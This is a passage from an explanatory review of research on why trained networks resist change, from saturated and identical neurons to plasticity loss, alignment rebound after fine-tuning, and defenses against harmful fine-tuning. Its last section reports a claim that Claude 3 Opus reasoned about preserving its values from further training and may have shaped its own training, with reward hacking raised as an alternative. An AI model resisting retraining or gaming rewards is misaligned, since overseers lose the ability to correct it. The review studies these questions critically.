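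A unit is saturated when changing its summed input z barely changes its output. The sigmoid, an older activation function, maps any z to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is 0.25 at z = 0 but only 0.000045 at z = 10, where the output is already 0.99995. The gradients for the unit's incoming weights are therefore about 5,500 times smaller at z = 10 than they would be at z = 0.

Unlike a dead unit, a saturated one can be useful. If z is 10 for pictures of cats and −10 for all others, the unit is a reliable cat detector, and its incoming weights hardly change. But its outgoing weights still get full-sized gradients whenever it outputs nearly 1, so training can quickly cancel or reverse the detector's contribution without changing how it detects cats.

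Gradients can also shrink as they pass backward through the layers. The gradient for a weight in an early layer is a product that includes one factor for each later layer, equal to a weight times the slope of the activation function. The slope of the sigmoid is never above 0.25 (*Learning to Play*, 2026), so with weights of 1, ten sigmoid layers reduce the gradient to less than a millionth of its size.

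Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor at each layer, so the gradient shrinks toward zero if the factors are below 1 and explodes if they are above 1. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) studies this in networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, and credits a 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues with describing the problem in detail. It proposes gradient clipping to control exploding gradients. The ReLU activation function has a slope of 1 whenever it is active, so it doesn't shrink the gradient, and it has since become the default choice, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

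The same product of factors determines how much a small change in the early weight affects the output. If gradient descent can hardly move a weight, small random changes to it therefore also do little harm, as with a node deep in one of Langdon's trees. The protection from gradients is weaker, however, because Adam compensates for gradients that are small but not zero.

### Sets that SGD cannot leave

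*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) describes a more durable trap, the invariant set. This is a region of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it has entered, whatever the learning rate, batch size or batch order. The paper concentrates on two kinds, which occur in most networks.

One kind contains networks with a vanished neuron, whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. As in the earlier a·b·x model with a = b = 0, the zeros on each side of the neuron make the slopes on the other side zero. This requires an activation function that outputs 0 when its input is 0, as ReLU and most other modern ones do.

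In networks of the other kind, two neurons in the same layer have identical weights and biases. The two neurons produce the same output on every example and affect the rest of the network in the same way, so they get the same update.

For example, suppose a model with two neurons predicts a₁w₁x + a₂w₂x, with both w's equal to 1 and both a's equal to 0.5. The training example is x = 1 with correct answer 2. The prediction is 1, so the squared error has a slope of −2 for each a and −1 for each w. With a learning rate of 0.1, both a's rise to 0.7 and both w's to 1.1. The prediction rises to 1.54, and the two neurons are still identical.

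Gradient updates can therefore change a network's weights without moving them out of an invariant set. The identical neurons change with every batch and can learn a new task together, but they can't learn different things, so the network behaves as if it had one neuron fewer.

| Part | Does the loss change its weights? | Does it affect the output? | What can free it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inactive ReLU unit | No | No | New inputs or changes in earlier layers |
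| Saturated sigmoid unit | Incoming weights barely, outgoing weights yes | Yes | Adaptive step sizes or changes in earlier layers |
| Vanished neuron | No | No | Random noise in its weights |
| Identical neurons | Yes, all in the same way | Yes, as one neuron | Noise that differs between them |

A network has many of these sets. One with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 sets in which a particular neuron has vanished and 9,900 in which a particular pair of neurons in the same layer is identical. But random starting weights almost never lie in any of them, so the sets matter only if training moves the weights toward them.

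### How noise pulls parameters toward a trap

Chen and colleagues show that the noise in SGD can draw parameters toward such sets, an effect they call stochastic collapse.

Let θ be the distance from an invariant set. Close to the set, both the average gradient and the random differences between batches are proportional to θ, so each step multiplies θ by a random factor. Suppose this factor is 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. Then θ goes to zero in nearly all runs, because one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.8, and fifty of each shrink it by a factor of about 70,000. The average of θ over all runs still grows by 5% per step, because θ becomes very large in a few of them.

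For a single parameter, the set at θ = 0 attracts SGD if

L''(0) + D''(0)/2 > 0

and does not if the sum is negative. L''(0) is the curvature of the loss at the set. It is negative if the loss falls as θ moves away, in which case the average gradient pushes θ out. D is the strength of the gradient noise, and D''(0) describes how quickly the noise grows with distance from the set. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

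Suppose L''(0) = −1 and D''(0) = 3. The sum L''(0) + D''(0)/2 is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the set attracts SGD even though it sits at a local maximum of the loss. If we halve the ratio of learning rate to batch size, D''(0) falls to 1.5, the sum becomes −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, and SGD escapes. The switch happens at two-thirds of the original ratio.

The sum also determines how fast the typical distance from the set changes. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, this distance is proportional to e^(−0.5t) in the first case and e^(0.25t) in the second. By t = 10, it has shrunk to 0.7% of its starting value in the first case and grown twelvefold in the second.

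For networks with many parameters, Chen and colleagues give a condition that guarantees attraction, but SGD might also collapse when a network does not meet it. The condition comes from an approximation that replaces SGD's separate steps with continuous random motion.

Collapse can make a network worse at its training task. In one simulation, the loss was (θ² − 1.5)²/4, which is zero at θ = ±1.22 and 0.56 at θ = 0. θ settled near one of these minima when the noise was weak, but collapsed to 0 and stayed there when the noise was strong.

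A single neuron that learns from answers with random errors vanishes if this noise, multiplied by the learning rate, is large enough compared with the strength of the relationship between inputs and answers. Noise therefore tends to remove neurons that have little to learn rather than ones that do important work.

### Evidence from trained image classifiers

Chen and colleagues trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and compared the weights of neurons in the same layer. They counted two neurons as identical if the difference between their weights was less than 10% of the weights' size. Several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the theory requires.

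Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, and training longer at a high rate had the same effect, even after the training loss had leveled off. The longer runs were also more accurate on new images once the learning rate was lowered. Chen and colleagues suggest that this loss of independent neurons kept the networks from fitting accidental patterns in the training data.

The evidence that noise caused the collapse is less clear. All the image experiments used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and can make neurons identical without any noise. Raising the learning rate also strengthens this shrinking, so it doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Another experiment kept the weight decay the same but gave some images random wrong labels, and networks trained with more wrong labels had fewer independent neurons. This is better evidence for the theory,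 although wrong labels also weaken the signal that would keep neurons apart.

A smaller batch should in theory act like a higher learning rate, but the number of independent neurons changed with batch size in complicated ways. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is how they sampled and randomly altered the images, which the theory does not model.

### Weight decay and rare examples

Ziyin (2023) explains in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* why weight decay can favor networks with identical neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer doesn't change a network's output, so the original and swapped networks have the same loss. Averaging their weights gives a network in which the two neurons are identical and the sum of squared weights is smaller. For instance, if the neurons have weights of 3 and 1, the squares add up to 10, but if both weights are 2, they add up to 8. Strong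 enough weight decay therefore makes the averaged network the better solution, even if it fits the data less well.

Ziyin also trained a ResNet-18 with and without weight decay. Groups of neurons with nearly the same activity appeared with weight decay and were rare without it, so weight decay probably also contributed to Chen and colleagues' clusters. In smaller models without weight decay, strong gradient noise alone produced solutions with many vanished parameters or redundant directions. These solutions disappeared when Ziyin removed the symmetry from the model, which is good evidence that the symmetry causes them.

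SGD can also get stuck near an invariant set without being inside it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, prove this for a network with two ReLU neurons. The network first learns a task that makes the neurons point in nearly the same direction, and is then trained on a task that requires them to separate.

The neurons respond differently only to inputs that activate one and not the other. If the angle between them is δ, measured in radians, a random input does this with probability δ/π. Only these inputs push the neurons apart. On all the others, both neurons get the same kind of update, and weight decay helps to draw them closer together. The expected number of separating inputs in all future training, if none has yet arrived, is about

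b × δ / (π × k × η)

where b is the batch size, k the strength of weight decay and η the learning rate. In one run, b was 16, k was 0.05 and η was 0.001. The first task lasted 400,000 steps, enough for weight decay to shrink the angle by a factor of roughly 500 million. If the angle was about 1 radian at first, the formula gives about 0.0002 separating inputs.

Four SGD runs that continued from this point sampled none of these rare inputs and made no progress on the second task. Gradient descent on the average over all possible inputs solved the task because that average includes the rare ones. With a fixed amount of earlier training, SGD also recovers if its steps are small enough. The proof covers only about 1% of random starting points in a tiny network, so it shows that this kind of trap can occur but not how common it is in large networks.

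Other researchers have started to use these ideas to study how training proceeds rather than its outcome. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026), for example, adopts Chen and colleagues' definition of invariant sets and predicts that training changes qualitatively once parameters drift near such a set.

### Whether anything useful is protected

An intron and a vanished neuron both do nothing, but only the intron can protect its neighbors. A vanished neuron's own weights stay at zero, but it doesn't draw updates away from the neurons around it.

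Identical neurons contribute to the output, but training can change what they contribute. The trap only keeps them identical to each other. The proposed defense against gradient descent has the same weakness, because training can also change what its two identical modules contribute.

Gradient updates also don't reach inactive ReLU units, even when their weights aren't zero. Suppose a unit computes x − 10 before the ReLU and has learned to respond to inputs around 12. If new training data contain only inputs below 5, the unit is inactive on all of them and its weights don't change. When an input of 12 appears again, the unit responds as before. Similarly, selection can't affect the branch of a program that runs only when x is above 15 if no test case reaches it.

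This protection has limits. Other parts of the network may change during the new training and alter the output for x = 12. Weight decay slowly shrinks the unit's weights even when their gradients are zero. Most importantly, anyone who knows which inputs activate the unit can include them in the training data, and gradient descent will then change the unit normally.

Noise frees vanished and identical neurons just as easily. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) enlarged trained networks by copying their units. The copies stayed identical under both SGD and Adam. In simple networks, adding noise 1% the size of the gradient for a single step was enough to make them start separating. In vision transformers, a more complex kind of image network, the copies also separated after a small disturbance, but not by much. These structures are therefore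 the opposite of padded programs, which withstand random changes but not directed ones.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

If training leaves more and more units inactive or redundant, the network should have trouble learning new tasks. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it learned earlier.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) shows on several problems that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. In one, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of image, such as cats and houses, then another pair, and so on for thousands of tasks. The tasks did not get harder on average. On early tasks, the best networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

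In another experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object. Five kinds were added at a time, and training continued on the earlier ones. Earlier training helped the network at first, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

A simulated ant-like robot lost plasticity even though its task stayed the same. Its training data still varied, because they depended on its own behavior. The robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt to walk. By then, most of the units in its network were dormant.

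Dohare and colleagues looked for the causes of the loss of plasticity in a series of 800 tasks based on handwritten digits, each task with the pixels rearranged differently. Up to 25% of the ReLU units died. The weights also grew, which can slow learning, and more of the units became redundant. With Adam, the share of dead units rose early and leveled off at about 60%, and the loss of plasticity was much worse.

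The best remedy was Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation algorithm, which trains the network normally but occasionally replaces the least useful units. A unit's usefulness is a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it doesn't disturb the network at first. Because its output is not always zero, its outgoing weights can grow, unlike those of a vanished neuron.

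In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm eliminated plasticity loss by replacing only about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 steps. Penalizing large weights also helped on many tasks, and it helped more when combined with small random changes to all weights.

Dohare and colleagues describe their algorithm as a form of variation and selection among units. The algorithm selects for usefulness and removes the units that gradients no longer reach. It also deliberately shields new units from replacement for a set number of steps, since they would otherwise be the least useful units in the network.

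### Causes and scale

Inactive and identical units only partly explain why networks get worse at learning new tasks. Joudaki and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 40 image tasks and found that these units became more common as accuracy fell. They argue that compression produces them, because it makes a network simpler and better at its current task but leaves fewer distinct units for the next one.

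Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, easily separated Joudaki and colleagues' artificial copies of units. But in Dohare and colleagues' digit experiment, it worsened the loss of plasticity without noticeably changing the number of dead units. Separating identical units is therefore not always enough to prevent that loss.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, note that researchers still disagree about the main cause of plasticity loss. They found that before networks stop learning well, the loss at the start of a new task becomes nearly flat in most directions. In one experiment, the loss still curved in many directions at task 50 but in only a few by task 300. Methods that preserved plasticity also preserved the curvature, whether they targeted dead units, large weights or something else. This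 is some evidence that these different symptoms reduce plasticity in a similar way. It also suggests that flatness is not purely beneficial, since a network needs some directions in which small changes affect the loss on the new task.

Loss of plasticity may also depend on how quickly tasks change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is smaller when tasks change gradually. Gradual change does not always prevent it, since Dohare and colleagues also saw networks get worse on a task in which single input bits changed from time to time.

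Size alone could make large language models less vulnerable to plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, using models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each turn. After each full cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

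All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, but larger ones took longer to reach that point. The smallest got worse right after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token stages before the decline began was about

0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. But the prediction goes well beyond the sizes that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested.

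Plasticity also declined when three of the smaller models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not necessary for the decline. In one layer of the model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units were nearly inactive. But the model with 12 million parameters kept losing plasticity after its share of such units had stopped rising. Neither this share nor any of the other measurements fully explained the decline.

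### Selection for resistance or a side effect

Nothing in ordinary training rewards a unit for resisting change. Units that stop changing can still accumulate, even if each dies by accident, because they rarely recover. In the digit experiment, inputs were never negative, and a ReLU unit in the first layer that died stayed dead. If 0.036% of the living units died during each task and none recovered, 25% would be dead after 800 tasks.

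In this limited sense, resistance to change explains why dead units become common. Stochastic collapse is an even clearer case, because a set of parameter values attracts SGD only if the noise disappears there. Parameters collect where random updates become small. This requires no reproduction, and the parameters don't have to be good for the network.

Under the protection hypothesis, padding accumulates because it protects a program, but inactive or redundant units in a network accumulate whether or not they protect anything. A network that has lost plasticity can still forget old tasks while learning new ones badly, because its identical neurons and other active units keep changing.

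Developers could add some real selection by training several networks and keeping the best. Chen and colleagues' more collapsed networks were also more accurate on new images, so developers could end up keeping networks that may be harder to retrain. No one in these studies tested that, but the developers would be selecting for accuracy, and resistance to change would be a side effect.

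## Whether trained language models resist retraining

Developers pretrain a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it on far less data to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers call this second stage alignment. A little more fine-tuning often undoes the alignment, sometimes even when the new data are harmless. A network that loses its alignment but keeps what it learned in pretraining may seem to contain something that protects itself from modification.

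### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior during fine-tuning. Rebound means that the more fine-tuning has changed a model, the faster the model reverts when it is then trained in the opposite direction.

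One explanation for why trained language models might resist retraining treats a model as a way to compress text. Likely words get short codes, so a word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Lowering the training loss shortens the code for the training data. But a model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so its capacity is divided among the data sets it is trained on.

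In a simplified version, each extra unit of capacity halves the loss per example on the data set that gets it. The total loss is then lowest when every data set contributes equally. Suppose pretraining used a million examples and alignment a thousand, and each data set contributes 10 to the total loss. The loss per example is then 0.00001 on the pretraining data and 0.01 on the alignment data. If a third data set takes some of the capacity and raises both contributions to 11, the loss per example rises by 0.000001 on the pretraining data and 0.001 on the alignment data, a thousand times as much.

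Ji and colleagues prove a related result, that training a model on a small new data set worsens its compression of each older data set in inverse proportion to the older set's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the looser spring further.

According to the paper, the proof's main theoretical limitation is its assumption about how the data are distributed. A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all the data sets at once, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data. Pretraining still affects fine-tuning through the current parameters, but the gradient does not depend on how many examples it took to produce them.

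### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on three equal parts of a data set and saved a copy after each part. They then trained these copies on each other's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers moves it back toward pretraining, while training an earlier copy on a later copy's answers moves it further along the fine-tuning path.

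Training a model back toward an earlier state gave a lower training loss than training it forward in all 27 comparisons, which covered three data sets and three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The difference varied widely, with losses of 0.227 and 0.323 in one comparison and 0.1719 and 0.1721 in another.

But the two directions use different texts. If later copies write more varied answers, those answers are harder to predict, so training in the forward direction will give a higher loss even if it is no harder to move a model that way. Ji and colleagues' comparison of training losses doesn't separate resistance to training from differences in how predictable the texts are.

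In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, which were either favorable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. Models that had seen more positive examples started with better scores, but they got worse faster and ended with lower scores than the others. After the first drop, the decline slowed.

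The drop was faster, and the later decline slower, in larger Qwen models (the sizes tested were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters). The same happened in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more tokens (words or pieces of words), from 2 to 3 trillion.

Some of this is expected, since training on negative examples should make a model more negative. Surprisingly, though, the models with more positive training ended up less positive than the others. If positive and negative examples simply moved a model in opposite directions along one line, a model that started out more positive would stay more positive.

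### A pull back without protection

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve the size of the pretraining data. Let P be the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer. In the simplest case, where training on one answer has no side effects on similar ones, a small step with learning rate η changes P by

η × P × (1 − P) × (rebound + drive)

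The drive measures how strongly the new data favor the model's acceptable answers over its unacceptable ones. The rebound is

−P × C₊ + (1 − P) × C₋

C₊ measures how concentrated the model's acceptable answers are. It is 1 if the model always gives the same acceptable answer and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. C₋ measures the same thing for unacceptable answers.

Suppose P is 0.9 and the model spreads its unacceptable answers evenly over ten possibilities. If it also spreads its acceptable answers evenly over ten, the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. If it splits them evenly between only two, the rebound is −0.45 + 0.01 = −0.44, so P falls 5.5 times as fast when the new data favor neither kind of answer. Extensive fine-tuning on similar examples can concentrate a model's answers on fewer possibilities, which could explain why models with more positive training fell faster.

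The pull can also be toward acceptable answers. If P is 0.1 and the unacceptable answers are the concentrated ones, the rebound is +0.44. Huang, Chen and Dong observed reversals in experiments on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment (general bad behavior caused by fine-tuning on narrow bad examples). In their safety experiments, changing the variety of the training data had effects consistent with the formula.

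The first term is only part of the ordinary prediction error, although it is called a force, so no part of the network has to detect or oppose retraining. Each update raises the probability of the answers in the data and lowers the probability of the answers the model currently predicts, especially those it predicts confidently. If the new data match the model's own answers, the drive cancels the rebound and P stays the same.

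Huang, Chen and Dong also found that a model that had lost its alignment relearned it faster than it had first learned it. The later fine-tuning had therefore not simply restored the pretrained model, even where the two models' behavior looked similar. Their formula is an approximation for small steps and assumes that training on one example keeps affecting others in a fairly stable way.

Some evidence points to a pull toward pretraining in particular. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by the size of their gradients. Training on large-gradient examples left the models' predictions closer to those of their pretrained versions than training on medium-gradient examples did, and it reduced safety more. In Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful requests succeeded 2.1% of the time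 before fine-tuning, 5.8% after training on medium-gradient examples and 18.4% after training on large-gradient ones.

The large-gradient examples tended to have short answers, whereas the aligned models usually wrote long ones. This difference in length may explain much of the effect. Bach and colleagues also checked whether larger gradients pointed more directly back toward the pretrained parameters. They found modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the last layer and no clear relationship in the middle layers.

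### Longer pretraining can make models more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining made several models less robust to change, the opposite of what one might expect if training favored networks that withstand it. OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, kept improving as pretraining continued from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions on the same instruction data, choosing the best learning rate for each. Afterward, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a reasoning test. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and they did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

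To find the cause, the researchers pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise did more damage to the predictions of models with more pretraining. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which changes the parameters in a directed way, also did more damage to these models' original abilities.

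Springer and colleagues explain this with a simple network that multiplies two d × d weight matrices and learns one feature at a time. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But if noise with standard deviation γ later disturbs every weight, having learned that feature adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added loss is 0.5σ. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 to the loss from noise, so learning it lowers the total loss even if noise follows. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.04 but adds 0.1 to the loss from noise. Ordinary training learns this feature anyway, because nothing disturbs the weights during training. An evolution strategy with the same noise would not learn it, because it optimizes the average performance of disturbed copies.

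These results suggest another reading of Ji and colleagues' TinyLlama experiment. TinyLlama is about the size of OLMo-1B and had a similar amount of pretraining. If later versions are more sensitive to any update, a small set of negative examples should change them faster, even if they aren't pulled more strongly toward the pretraining data. But sensitivity alone doesn't explain why the later decline was slower.

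### The role of the learning rate

Later studies link this fragility to how models are trained, particularly to lowering the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. A high learning rate keeps gradient descent out of very sharp valleys, so lowering it lets the network move into sharper regions, where small changes do more damage.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute overtraining to this increase in sharpness. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each, and all four lost some of their general abilities. Among models that reached the same fine-tuning loss, those trained with higher learning rates lost more.

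Their measurements suggest why. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the change in the network's internal features but less than doubled the drop in loss. Reaching the same loss in large steps therefore changed more of what pretraining had built. They acknowledge that no one has definitively shown that large language models follow the usual relationship between learning rate and sharpness.

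Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found a similar pattern in much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. They studied quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. After the learning rate fell, rounding did more damage even as the models otherwise improved, largely regardless of how much data they were trained on. Longer training may therefore matter less than changes in the learning rate.

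Springer and colleagues' experiments on small models complicate this explanation, because the learning rate ended at zero for every model, yet the models with more pretraining were still more fragile. However, a schedule stretched over 32 times as many tokens also spends 32 times as many tokens at low learning rates, so these experiments don't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more time at low rates.

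Training can make models more robust if developers optimize for robustness. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with SAM, a method for finding parameters whose neighbors also have low loss. In models with 60 million parameters, SAM reduced the damage from random noise and quantization. With the most training data, rounding the weights to 4 bits did a third to half as much damage as after ordinary training.

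Developers usually switch abruptly from the pretraining objective to the fine-tuning objective. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining did less harm when the switch was gradual or when fine-tuning included some pretraining examples. Those examples contribute to every gradient, so they pull the model toward the pretraining objective. Ji and colleagues' theorem describes this joint training better than it describes ordinary fine-tuning.

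### A gate that blocks gradients

Designers can build a network that resists certain updates. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for developers who release a model's weights but want to prevent others from training the model to answer harmful requests. Most of the weights remain trainable, but a small added component is supposed to stay fixed.

The component sits after the network's last main layer. Its first part multiplies the internal state h, a list of numbers, by a factor that depends on h and a fixed table W. The developers choose W so that h × W is close to zero for known harmful examples, which makes the gradients through the first part tiny for them. A second part, the inverse adapter, reverses the multiplication, so the model's answers stay the same.

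However, these two parts cannot block a gradient by themselves. In one dimension, the first part turns h into W × h³ and the second recovers h with a cube root. With W = 0.0001 and h = 1, their slopes are 0.0003 and about 3,333, which multiply to 1 under the chain rule. Together, the two parts leave the state unchanged, so they also leave the true gradient unchanged.

The experiments therefore depend on an explicit gate, which sets the gradient to zero whenever the ratio of the size of h × W to the size of h is below a threshold. Harmful examples tend to have low ratios, so the layers before the gate don't learn from them.

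Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning their last five layers on harmful examples. Without the gate, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark from 4% to 55% for Qwen and from 1% to 74% for Llama. With the gate, that share didn't change in any of six combinations of model and data set.

The test favored the defense because the developers' reference set covered every harmful example the attacker used, and the threshold was high enough to block them all. The gate came after the layers being trained, so those layers received no gradient. The unchanged results confirm that the gate works on examples the reference set covers, but they don't show how well it works on others.

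Separating harmful from harmless data is also difficult. The gate let all the harmless examples through on two of the three data sets, but on the hardest one it blocked 21% of them for Qwen and 31% for Llama. The exact method of choosing W works for only 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and data. An approximate version handles more, but with 500 harmful examples it let only a little over 60% of harmless ones through.

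The gate can also stop blocking harmful examples after other training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen on harmless data unlike the data they had used to set the gate's threshold. The protection stayed intact at a low learning rate, but at a much higher rate the share of harmful examples blocked fell from 100% to zero. The training had changed the internal states the gate depends on.

The design also depends on nobody removing, bypassing or retraining the component, which would be hard to guarantee once the weights are public. It protects only against updates that use backpropagated gradients, so it would not stop an evolution strategy.

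### Defenses that trainers add temporarily

A trainer can also influence what a model learns by adding something during fine-tuning and removing it afterward. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods. Preventative steering pushes the model toward an unwanted trait by adding numbers to its internal state, while inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait. Because the addition already supplies the trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the model to learn it from the training data.

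For example, suppose a model has a trait at strength 1, and a strength of 3 best fits the training data. Ordinary training raises the model's own strength to 3. If steering adds 2 during training, the total is already 3, so the model's own strength stays at 1. If steering adds 4, the total is 5, so training lowers the model's own strength to −1. Removing the steering in that case leaves the model with less of the trait than it started with.

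Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written in an "evil" style and had another model rate the results from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 92 after ordinary training, about 33 with steering and about 32 with prompting. They also found that the gradient pushed the internal state toward the trait without a defense, had close to zero push with prompting, and pushed it away from the trait with steering.

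Reversing this push during one round of training on the evil data lowered the rating from 90 to 0.5. Forcing a push toward the trait while training on ordinary data raised the rating from 0 to 98. Making the same changes along a random direction had almost no effect.

But the push is only part of the explanation. When no other defense was used, setting it to zero barely changed how much of the trait the model learned. Removing this part of the gradient weakened the defense under steering but didn't eliminate it, and made no difference under prompting. The forced changes also made the models' answers less coherent, and prolonging the changes eventually made the answers incoherent.

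Both defenses can also block useful learning. Grant and colleagues added a harmless habit to the evil data by writing every answer in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model's answers were 99% capitals, but either defense reduced this to little more than half. Stronger settings stopped nearly all of the evil style but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. Steering worked poorly against some traits. On a smaller Qwen model, the rating for making things up was 98.5 with steering and 99.2 without it.

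The gate and these temporary additions show that a network's structure or activity can keep it from learning something through gradient descent. In both cases, designers chose what to block and built the means to do it. Neither study tests whether ordinary training would produce anything similar.

### Claims that a model influenced its own training

Researchers have trained models to resist reinforcement learning, and some of those models did resist it. It is much less clear whether any model has protected or strengthened its own values during ordinary training.

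The February 2026 essay *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* argues that Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, might have resisted retraining. The essay develops an idea from Janus, a pseudonymous researcher. In later experiments, Claude 3 Opus reasoned about preserving its values from further training more often than other models did. It also tended to explain its good intentions at length, even when nobody had asked.

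According to the hypothesis, the model's habit of writing about good motives affected its original training. Writing about these motives made the rest of an answer more likely to reflect them. When training rewarded the answer, it also reinforced the motives, which made similar answers more common. The network would not need to block any gradients for this to happen, because in reinforcement learning a model's outputs affect its later updates.

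The essay supports this with evidence that training on narrow examples can have broad effects. For instance, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds also became more old-fashioned in other answers. The essay adds that rewarding an answer mainly strengthens the units that were active while the model wrote it, because inactive units receive little or no gradient. But penalties also change the active units, so this mechanism doesn't protect them.

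The essay concedes that Claude 3 Opus probably did not do this deliberately under normal training conditions. If so, its behavior was not gradient hacking in the original sense. Commenters raised other objections. One pointed out that Anthropic first used character training, which teaches a model particular traits, on the Claude 3 models, and reported that other models showed a similar style after such training. Another argued that the behavior might simply be reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its developers did not intend. This commenter added that influencing reinforcement learning is much easier than influencing gradient descent on fixed data, so the case would provide little evidence about Millidge's argument.

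The hypothesis also differs from resistance to retraining. If the training rewarded explanations of good motives, the supposed feedback loop pushed in the same direction as the reward, so it may have amplified the training without having to overcome it.

Most of the essay's evidence comes from the finished model and can't show how the habit arose or what effect it had during training. A more direct test would train copies of the same model with and without these explanations, reward the rest of each answer in the same way, then compare how the copies behave and how easily later training changes them.
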